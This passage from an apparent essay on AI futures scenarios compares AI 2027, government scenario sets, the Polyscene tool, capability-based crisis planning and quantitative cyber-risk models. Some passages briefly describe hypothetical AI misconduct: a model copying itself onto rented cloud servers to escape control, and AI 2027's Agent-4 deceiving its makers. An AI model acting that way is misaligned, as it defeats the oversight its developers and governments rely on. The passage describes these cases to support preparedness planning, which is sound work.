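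*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew about 100 million American viewers in November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more important to the public. They attribute its success to memory, since pupils had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of older viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People have no such images of an AI takeover, although they do have them of mass unemployment.

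President Reagan saw *The Day After* before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. The film affected him strongly, but at first he drew from it a conclusion he already held. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing a class of missiles. Admirers of the film connect it to the treaty, but the diary doesn't show that one led to the other.

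### A mention or a decision

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read Daniel Kokotajlo's paper, AI 2027. He was speaking to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo, earlier that month. In the Vance interview, reprinted as *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

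Some readers considered Vice President Vance's comments a triumph for AI 2027, since he had discussed a pause without dismissing it. Others saw a complete failure, because he treated a pause mainly as something that could help China. Both judgments rest on one interview answer. American officials had talked about beating China in technology for years before AI 2027, so Vance probably didn't get that view from the story. The administration's policy didn't become more cautious afterwards, and its AI Action Plan, published that summer, favoured faster development. The interview does show that AI 2027 got a very senior politician's attention within two months of publication, which is unusual for a small research group.

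The UK Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It supports departments with briefings and workshops, and it hopes the 2026 set will become a common baseline, so that the Treasury and the health department no longer plan for different futures without realising it. The foreword and introduction to the 2026 set do not name a policy that a department changed because of the scenarios.

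The Department of Health and Social Care came closest to showing a changed decision when it adapted the British set and kept only the three scenarios in which AI is advanced. That choice determines what the department plans for and will affect later choices. To show that the scenarios changed a decision, one would want the department's plans from before and after the workshop, and a reason for the difference that refers to the scenarios. Comparison with a similar department that had not held a workshop would help to rule out other causes. Governments rarely publish drafts, so some changes will have left no public trace. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect, but it does not justify claiming that they had one.

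The evidence for other apparent cases has the same gap. Players in RAND's games agree that plans are missing, but somebody still has to write them. Share prices fell after the Citrini memo, but nobody has shown that the memo caused the fall.

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether her bill would reduce it to 10%. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how AI capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic policies, and agreeing in advance on signs that would trigger a review. For example, a labour ministry could agree to reopen its retraining plan if graduate hiring fell by a fifth in a year. A scenario can suggest which sign to watch, and the written trigger would then be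 evidence that the scenario had influenced the ministry's planning.

### When a story changes the future it describes

A forecast about people can change what they do and so alter its own chance of coming true, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. Chip companies then used it as a baseline for their plans, each knowing that it would fall behind if it failed to keep that pace. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

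A warning can also look wrong because it helped prevent the crisis it described. Suppose a crisis has a 30% chance of happening, and a scenario persuades a government to take precautions that reduce the chance to 10%. In 90 cases out of 100 no crisis comes, and critics say the author exaggerated. In 70 of those 90 cases there would have been no crisis anyway, and in the other 20 the warning prevented one. Nobody can tell from a single quiet decade which kind of case it was. Authors can protect themselves a little by publishing in advance their estimates of the risk with and without precautions.

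Stories about an AI race can be self-fulfilling because each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two governments would both slow AI development if each thought the other was at least 60% likely to slow down. If both estimates start at 70%, both governments slow down. If a persuasive story about an unavoidable race lowers both estimates to 50%, they race, and the story looks accurate even though nothing about the technology has changed. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so an error about timing or rivalry can spread through the whole group and reinforce itself.

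AI 2027 is open to this criticism because it depicts a committee voting to continue for fear of China. The reply is that keeping quiet about a race would not stop it, and that both countries lose everything in the scenario's race ending, so a reader who accepts the plot has a strong reason to want a deal. Experiments could test whether readers draw that lesson or conclude that the other side won't stop.

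*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small pilot in which 42 people from an online forum's chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first considered a crisis scenario and decided how to respond to it. That half gave higher estimates of cooperation overall (p = 0.04), although 38% of them had authorised a military strike in the scenario. This suggests that reading about conflict need not make people despair of avoiding it, but with so few participants, all from one community, the result could easily disappear in a larger study.

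### Fear, fatalism and dates that pass

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction is a bad subject for a campaign because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to grasp dangers unlike any they have experienced. On this view, many readers will find the pace of AI 2027 unrealistic and dismiss the scenario. The researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

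The test ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message can still have some effect. Choosing a message in a survey is also easier than signing a petition. The campaigners' focus groups also weaken the case for messages about jobs. People cared deeply about employment but seldom connected it with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. A systemic scenario could address this by showing why a clerk who retrains may still find no work when everyone else has retrained too.

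Fear can turn into fatalism if readers think the outcome is settled. The cinemagoers in Lowe's study wanted to do something about the climate but didn't know what. Scenario writers have responded to this problem by adding endings in which people act, as in AI 2027's slowdown and, at much greater length, in AI 2040. These endings help only if they show actions that readers can take. A voter in Leeds can't influence a committee vote in Washington, but she could ask her MP what happens to the local council's budget if office jobs disappear.

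Specific dates can gradually damage the credibility of warnings about AI. Kokotajlo moved his main estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in 2026. Sarma and colleagues rightly call such revisions healthy, since a forecaster who never changes an estimate is ignoring evidence, but the public sees a group that named one year and then another. Headlines leave out that even the most likely year may well pass without AGI. If it does, opponents of regulation will quote the scenario's title against other warnings, including those from people who never accepted the date.

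The usual defence of giving dates is that a vague warning would be worse because nobody could check it. That is a good reason to include dates in a scenario, but not to put one in the title. Readers should be able to find the probabilities as easily as the plot.

Even an accurate scenario raises an ethical question when its author wants to persuade. The summary of Ward's study leaves open whether making people more concerned is good, and mentions that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in frightening viewers about nuclear power. A fair standard is whether readers would be just as worried if they knew what the author knows. A writer who thinks an outcome has a 10% chance but narrates it as a certainty, without disclosing that estimate, fails this standard even if the cause is good.

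Personalised stories make the question more pressing. Ashkinaze and colleagues published their software as an open research tool, and it made risks feel closer even to people with unfavourable views of AI. A health ministry could use it to prepare families for a cyberattack on hospitals, but a company could also use it to show each voter a story in which she loses her job because Parliament regulated AI. Voters would have no printed copies to compare with one another.

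## How can the quality of a scenario be judged?

A scenario can be badly made even if it holds a reader's attention or worries a minister. Before the dates it describes, readers can check whether its events could happen, whether its parts are consistent and whether anyone could use it. Once those dates have passed, they can compare it with what happened. Careful scenarios often don't come true and careless ones can, so the two kinds of check sometimes give different results.

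### Five checks before the date arrives

A scenario is plausible if it could happen. To check this, a reader looks for the cause of each event and each actor's reason for acting. In the story of the insurers, one firm automates and its rivals follow because they cannot match its prices, which is a believable reason. If the rivals had automated at a loss for no stated reason, a reader could reject that step without estimating any probabilities.

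A scenario is internally consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. The British government's team checked for conflicts between pairs of features in the same future, but a story can also contradict itself over time. The Citrini memo, for instance, describes a recession in 2027 and then implies that output held up.

Diversity is a property of a set of scenarios, and it requires the scenarios to differ in structure. The simplest check is to write down how each main uncertainty turns out in each scenario and look for scenarios with the same outcomes. Five stories about mass unemployment, each in a different industry, would fail this check even if they shared no characters or events.

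A scenario's relevance depends on who is reading it. A labour ministry can check whether the scenario bears on a decision it faces, such as whether to fund a retraining scheme. The OECD's four trajectories leave out jobs, so they would be more useful to an agency that has to plan tests of future AI models than to the ministry.

A transparent scenario lets outsiders find its assumptions, the futures its authors left out and how confident they were. One way to check this is to ask someone who did not help write it to name the assumptions its ending depends on. Many readers of AI 2027 would struggle, because one of those assumptions, that AIs stop reasoning in English, is in an optional box.

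Drawing on the planning literature, Abdelwahed and colleagues add the criterion that a scenario should challenge what an organisation expects. This can conflict with plausibility, since people tend to find familiar futures more believable. Reviewers who cut whatever seems far-fetched may remove the futures they would have learned most from. It helps to require that, before rejecting a scenario, they identify a step in it that could not happen.

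### Polyscene

Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, turns most of these criteria into rules a computer can apply. An analyst first describes the actors in a situation, what each of them wants, which events are possible and what each event requires. The program then searches through the chains of events up to a chosen length, called the budget, and accepts only those that pass all the rules.

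A simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise illustrates the rules. It involves an oil cartel, an oil-importing country, and that country's ally, which has a hostile neighbour. Five events are possible: war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally, the cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, or the importer's economy grows.

| Chain of events | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| War, resupply, embargo | Accepted | Each event leads to the next, and the importer can afford less oil |
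| Cartel splits, economy grows | Accepted | The importer can afford more oil |
| War, resupply | Irrelevant | The importer's ability to buy oil has not changed |
| War, cartel splits, economy grows | Implausible | Nobody responds to the war |
| War, resupply, embargo, cartel splits | Inconsistent | A divided cartel cannot enforce an embargo |

The plausibility rules come mostly from software that writes stories. Every action must serve the actor's own aims, respond to something another actor did, or prepare for an action that does one of these. An event that nobody chose, such as the outbreak of war, must lead somebody to act.

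The program measures diversity by counting different endings. In the Shell example, an ending is defined by whether the cartel is united and whether the region is at war, which gives four possible endings. Shell already expected a united cartel in a region at peace, so that ending does not count as challenging. A chain of three events can reach two of the other endings, while the last, a divided cartel in a region at war, takes four. An analyst can therefore determine exactly how much of the range of endings a set of scenarios covers, and whether a given chain qualifies as a scenario.

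If an analyst counts endings, two stories that reach the same ending by different routes count as one. A sudden AI takeover and the slow loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* could both end with humans out of power, yet a government would prepare for them very differently. To distinguish them, the analyst would have to include the speed of the change among the facts that define an ending.

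Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. With a limit of five events, it produced eight endings, and across these, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. By the start of 2026 three pairs had fought, all of them among the program's five: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, since anyone who read the news in 2021 knew which of these countries were hostile to each other. The researchers also chose the six countries after the wars had happened, and they present the result as an illustration rather than a test.

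A story can follow all the model's rules and still be implausible. In one accepted story, Ukraine appeals for support to Iran, which the model lists as hostile to Ukraine, and then threatens Russia before the two go to war. Few diplomats would believe this sequence. The program also cannot produce events that the analyst left out of the model. During the drought at the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail, but no Polyscene scenario could include this because the model had no railway.

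An AI version would be harder to build. For wars, the researchers could start from an existing catalogue of interactions between states, but AI has no equally settled list of events.

### "What happens next?"

In 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed a test called scenario scrutiny, which needs no software. Someone who favours a policy has to write a believable story in which the policy makes the world better. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether any actor could do better for itself by behaving differently. If a country in the story keeps a treaty it would gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why.

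The group found the test useful on its own work. While drafting its next scenario, it wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then noticed that the two countries would struggle to check on each other, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and also changed its own present-day policy priorities.

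Its most developed example concerns liability, the idea that AI companies should pay for the harm their systems do. The example starts at the point in AI 2027 where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4, and perhaps lose control of it, or shut it down and give up the lead to DeepCent. A liability law might have prevented some risky product launches in earlier years, but it does little to change this choice.

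For example, suppose OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion, which is the most a court could take from it, and a disaster has a 10% chance. The law then adds at most $100 billion to the expected cost of carrying on, so the company carries on if it thinks its lead is worth $500 billion. The same law works well for an ordinary accident. A 10% chance of a $10 billion hospital failure costs the company $1 billion on average, so it would spend $200 million to remove the danger.

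The AI Futures Project accepts two replies to its example. A supporter of liability may be worried mainly about misuse, where courts survive to award damages, or may see the law as one part of a larger package. In the second case, the group suggests finding a future in which the law does matter and considering how much the main story had to change to get there. Supporters could also object that a strict law passed in 2026 might have changed what OpenBrain built, or what its insurers allowed, long before Agent-4 existed. Adding a policy to a finished plot at the worst moment is unfair, so the writer should restart the story from the year the law takes effect.

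The group admits that passing the test proves little, because a writer can also produce a believable story in which a bad policy succeeds. Long stories take time that officials do not have, and working out a future in detail can make its writer more confident while gaps remain. The group thinks the biggest risk may be planning too much around one future, since even the best guess may be unlikely. A reader of the post pointed out that leaders do not always follow their interests, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could shift American AI policy even if nothing substantive had changed. The test can allow for that if the writer states that an actor is behaving irrationally and explains why.

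### Ordinary readers and experts as judges

Some researchers ask members of the public to judge scenarios. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write short stories about harm from generative AI in the media. GPT-4 also wrote versions in which the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. Then 234 people rated how severe and plausible the harm was, how many people it affected and how much it fell on vulnerable groups. They thought the rules would reduce harm to workers and to well-being but would do little for social cohesion or security.

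Comparing two versions of one story is a good way to find out what readers think a policy would achieve, but it is weak evidence about the policy itself, because GPT-4 generated the policy's outcome in each case. If the severity rating falls from 4 to 3, the second story describes a milder harm, perhaps only because GPT-4 tends to write stories in which policies succeed.

The raters also disagreed a great deal. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reports an average agreement of 0.07 in the earlier data, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about chance. Larger panels can compensate. If 0.07 is the reliability of a single rating, the average of six ratings has a reliability of about 0.31, and the average of 36 about 0.73. The first study had six or seven ratings per story. For the second, the researchers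 recruited 109 people to rate 18 stories, which gives about 36 ratings per story.

The researchers needed dependable average ratings because they wanted a language model to reproduce them. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, but only 0.62 for plausibility, which matters most in a scenario. The researchers then used the model to compare packages of policies. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined into more than two billion packages. A search program repeatedly combined the better packages, had a model rewrite the stories as if each package were in force, and scored the results on harm reduction, cost and public support.

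The winning package depended heavily on how the three criteria were weighted. When all three counted equally, the program chose one or two measures. When only harm reduction counted, it chose an average of 44% of the available measures across three kinds of harm. In two-thirds of the runs that ignored cost, it picked at least one measure that the expert panel had called unworkable. Barnett and colleagues therefore offer the packages as a starting point for discussion, and stress that they measured perceived rather than actual harm reduction.

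The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts for probabilities. Members of its expert panel on AI read short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then estimate what share of the panel will choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. Because each member must choose one description, the shares add up to 100%, whereas the probabilities of overlapping scenarios may not. The estimates can later be scored against the panel's actual choices. However, the panel may choose a description that fits poorly because the others fit worse. If AI became superhuman at programming but stayed clumsy in the physical world, members would still have to choose a single description for this mixed result.

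### From a story to a list of capabilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply a more practical test, which is whether planners can turn scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do. In one of their examples, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely such an escape is, officials can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal power that agency would need to make the cloud company cut the model off.

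The method starts with a library of scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To make any bias visible, the researchers chose three either-or questions in advance for each threat, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. An earlier American list of capabilities was based on 15 planning scenarios, and it leaned towards terrorism because 12 of them were about terrorism.

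A capability here means an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model or restoring a damaged network. Raters decide whether a scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can then apply its own rule to these ratings. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, while another might count only those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

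In a pilot, coordination between institutions and between countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the strictest rule, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of those 12, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all.

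The researchers acknowledge that these results are tentative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did so themselves, and gave each at most two ratings. A full table with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells, each needing several judgements from several experts. The case for the method rests more on past failures of narrow planning than on these results. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid. The plan was built tightly around the flu scenario and failed, even though that scenario was close to what happened.

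This test works poorly for slow systemic harm. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible damage, because those show when to intervene. In one of their scenarios, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. They suggest that the list may have a gap, or that the problem does not call for an emergency response. The insurers story would probably give the same result. Planners could still use the test if they listed permanent capabilities instead of emergency ones. Transformation Economy, for example, implies that Britain would need monthly figures on who is losing work, a benefits system that can take on many new claimants, and revenue that does not depend on wages.

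### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains enough dates and figures to be graded against real events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compare its predictions with what happened and calculate a pace for each measure. A pace of 100% means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%. At that pace, 12 months of the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

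The team used this figure to revise the story's dates. In the story, the takeoff lasts throughout 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pushed the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the kind of average used. Kokotajlo used about 75%, which means that twelve months in the scenario take 16 months in reality. At that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. At 60%, it would do so in early 2028, so a modest difference in the estimated pace moves the date by more than half a year.

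The overall figure combines some very different results, including these from the February grading:

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of real software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

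A scenario's score can depend heavily on how its predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in February were about computing power, and most of those were on track. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The team instead averaged over categories so that computing power would not dominate, which is sensible but lowered the result by about ten points, to 65%. That difference is as large as the rise from 65% in February to 75% in August. The rise does not show that AI sped up, because the team also dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 predictions about computing power from the list between those dates.

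### Doubts about self-grading

The dispute over one figure shows how much a grade can depend on the grader. AI 2027's plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the February grading found that progress on this measure was only 17% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mostly reflected other things. Kokotajlo replied that the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story.

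To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose the story has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the story's starting point, it has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17%. Measured from its real starting point, it has gained 0.25, or 83%. Kokotajlo is right that the low figure does not mean progress was six times slower than expected. But an overestimated starting point is also an error, and nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so the team is comparing its old guess with its new one.

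Outsiders can reach a different verdict from similar evidence. On the software test in the table, the team expected a rise of 13 percentage points by mid-2025, counted 2.5, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's assessment, cites a score of 82% from late September and calls the prediction "remarkably close". It also gives a higher score than the team does for the same August model, probably because AI companies often publish a second figure for runs with extra computing power. The team graded itself more harshly than the reader did, so self-grading is not always generous. A more general problem with it is that the same people chose the predictions, the measures, the estimates and the average.

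It helps to compare a scenario's predictions with those of other forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for the same year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, and about half the revenue that AI companies earned. AI 2027 also overestimated the test scores and underestimated revenue, though its revenue figure was much closer.

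The average leaves out some of the scenario's larger errors. In reality, the race between American companies is close, which matters more to the plot than any test score because OpenBrain's lead leaves the decision to one committee. The story also has the Chinese state pulling its AI projects together by mid-2026, a section the team calls "more of a miss". The gap between the best Chinese and American models was about right, at six months in the story and seven in reality.

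Even if all of AI 2027's predictions so far were correct, they would be little evidence about its ending. Second Thoughts points out that people who expect an AI explosion and people who expect slower, messier change predict much the same events until AI is very capable. A reader of the blog described AI 2027 as two stories, a fairly ordinary one up to early 2027 and then an enormous leap. Lifland thinks careful observers will find evidence that distinguishes the two views earlier, but worries that many people will miss it. The 2025 predictions therefore test how well the team understands the industry, but hardly test whether Agent-4 would deceive its makers.

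### How older scenarios have aged

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" can be checked against more years of events. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander also worked on AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. But the essay was published more than a year before ChatGPT, and its forecasts of chip controls and training costs were specific enough that they could have been proved wrong. Its forecast about propaganda was less accurate, and a member of the AI 2027 team has acknowledged that propaganda was less effective than feared.

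Grading each of a scenario's claims separately is better than relying on a general impression, which tends to favour the author because readers remember the striking successes. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) applies this method to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. The outside grader found three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that openly available models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

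The British government's 2023 scenarios describe 2030, so nobody can score them yet, although their starting point soon became outdated. "AI Disappoints" looks like the weakest scenario, because even the slowest futures in the 2026 set go well beyond the AI of mid-2026. By then, only a few early signs of the predicted disruption to work had appeared. The 2026 team kept most of the uncertainties behind the 2023 scenarios, so the 2023 team had largely picked the right questions, even where its descriptions became outdated.

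### When a scenario does not happen

Most scenarios in a contrasting set will not happen, because they describe different futures. A warning can also be sound even if nobody acts on it and the danger never arrives. Suppose a scenario describes a cyberattack on hospitals that has a 10% chance of happening within ten years and would cost £2 billion. Backup systems costing £50 million would halve the damage. They would save £100 million on average, so buying them is a good decision. But there is a 90% chance that no attack happens, and a minister who judged the scenario by whether it came true would then call the systems a waste of money.

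A scenario deserves criticism when the conditions it assumes occur but the consequences it describes do not follow. If most British firms automated their office work and displaced staff quickly found jobs at similar pay, the mechanism in Transformation Economy would be wrong, or at least incomplete. If the firms never automated, the mechanism would remain untested. Stated probabilities also matter. If a predicted event does not happen, an author who gave it a 90% chance has more to explain than one who gave it 10%.

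Coming true does not prove that a scenario was good either, because it can get the event right and the cause wrong. In one of Polyscene's scenarios for the Suez Canal, container ships divert around Africa, as they began to do in December 2023. The ships in the scenario divert because of a blockage that the authorities later clear, whereas the real ships were avoiding attacks in the Red Sea. A factory that had read the scenario and stored extra parts would have been better prepared for either cause, but a canal authority that had bought more tugs would have been no better prepared for the attacks.

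## How do scenarios compare with quantitative risk models?

The factory owner who reads a scenario about ships diverting around Africa learns that she should store spare parts, but not how many. To decide that, she needs to know how likely a diversion is and what a delay would cost her. A quantitative risk model estimates both. It differs from timeline models, such as those behind AI 2027, which estimate when AI will reach a certain level of ability, because it estimates the harm that people might then do with that AI.

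### From an attack to a sum of money

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method they developed at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, mainly by working on cyberattacks. To estimate risk, they multiply the frequency of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, because AI could bring in newcomers or let existing criminals work faster. They also split the attack into steps that must all succeed. They estimate these quantities first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers who do use it.

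In the invented example below, criminals break into small firms, lock their files and demand a ransom.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then reaching the important machines | 40% | 48% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 25% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
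| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $47.5 million |

Without AI, the chance of success is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 2%, so 5,000 attempts produce 100 successful attacks. With AI, no input rises by more than a quarter, yet the damage more than doubles because the increases multiply.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so each expert gives a range as well as a best guess. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting spread of possible totals lets an analyst say, for instance, that there is a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $100 million a year. SaferAI's researchers draw all the values in each round from the same expert, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too.

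### Where the numbers come from

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its baseline figures for attacks without AI come from case studies and intelligence about past attacks. These data are poor because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often do not disclose attacks.

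The team relied on expert judgement to estimate the effect of AI. It chose problems from two tests of AI models, Cybench (security puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards), and ranked them by difficulty. An expert might then estimate how likely a ransomware gang would be to get into a small firm's systems if the gang's AI could solve every problem up to a given point in the ranking. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop run by superforecasters, and then revised them. A single risk model needed about 50 estimates from each expert. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

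The team therefore used human experts for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small firms. For the others, it had a language model play five imaginary security experts. Where both groups estimated the same model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected total damage to rise much more, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much. The results for the other eight models may therefore well be too low.

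The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked the latter. Another gave the same answers however capable the AI was. The experts also became less certain as the imagined AI improved, and a few extreme outcomes pulled the average simulated total above three-quarters of the individual totals.

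In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where AI helps criminals write convincing personal emails. AI that could solve all the chosen problems would increase the damage considerably more.

In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also found that their method of averaging contributed. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the best guess is $10 million both with and without AI. A range of $1–100 million gives an average of $23.5 million, while a range of $5–15 million gives $10 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original ones, so AI could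 seem to reduce the risk even where their best guess had not changed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the models can help show which risks deserve priority. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which also tries to estimate risk from tests of AI, similarly warns that its sample is small and its evidence fragmentary.

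### What each does better

| Task | Scenario | Quantitative risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking risks | No common measure | Expected losses, if the same people estimated them |
| Causal explanation | Motives and turning points | The contribution of each step |
| Unprecedented events | Easy to describe | No past rate to start from |
| Feedback between institutions | Each actor can respond to the others | Often missing |
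| Updating | May require a new plot | New inputs, while the structure still fits |
| Ease of understanding | Easy to follow and to believe too readily | Hard to follow, though the total is easy to quote |

A minister who can fund only one programme cannot rank the Open Frontier and Transformation Economy scenarios by risk, because neither has a probability or a total loss. She could rank two of SaferAI's models, but only if similar experts had estimated both, because a tenfold gap between human and simulated experts' estimates could easily reverse the order.

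Scenarios and quantitative risk models both explain causes, but in different ways. In the invented ransomware example, the higher chance of success accounts for 47% of the increase in damage, the extra groups and the extra attempts for 21% each, and the damage per attack for 11%. (Because the factors multiply, these shares are calculated from the logarithm of each increase.) SaferAI's researchers use the same calculation to see how AI helps attackers, and a related one to find the steps at which attacks usually fail. In their model of ransomware against small firms, attackers without AI find it harder to gain an administrator's powers than to move between machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines becomes the harder step, which is useful for a security manager to know. A scenario would instead explain why the gang chose small firms, or why the police had nobody to send.

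Multiplying a baseline by the effect of AI doesn't work well for events without precedent. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero attacks, and the result is zero whatever the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to invent the number of attackers from scratch. They would need an entirely different approach for threats that nobody has thought of.

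For anyone interested in systemic risk, the most serious gap in SaferAI's models is that they leave out feedback, holding defences constant as AI improves. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that criminals would launch far more attacks if these became very profitable, and that firms losing too much money would strengthen their defences. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, so that their estimates could allow for such reactions. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It hopes eventually to ask both kinds and use one to check the other. This is sensible, because a large difference between the two answers would show that the model lacks something or that the experts have not thought through the steps.

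Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. The story of the insurers describes a risk of this kind. Each firm's decision changes what its rivals, the mortgage lenders and the treasury do next, so the probabilities change as the story goes on. Economists can write equations for such reactions, but first they need an account of which institutions react to which, and a scenario can supply one.

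Quantitative risk models are easier to update than scenarios. When a new AI model is released, analysts can use its test scores to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. The AI 2027 team, by contrast, could not change the dates in its scenario without extensive rewriting. But updating from test scores works only while the tests still distinguish strong models from stronger ones. The same commenter thought benchmark scores revealed little about the likely impact of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

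Errors in a risk model are also easier to detect than errors in a scenario. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage but annual losses stay flat, they have to explain the difference. SaferAI had not yet compared its own models with real incidents when it published them.

### Six likely steps make an unlikely story

If a scenario has six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. The conjunction problem is that a reader could reasonably accept every step but should still expect the whole scenario not to come true.

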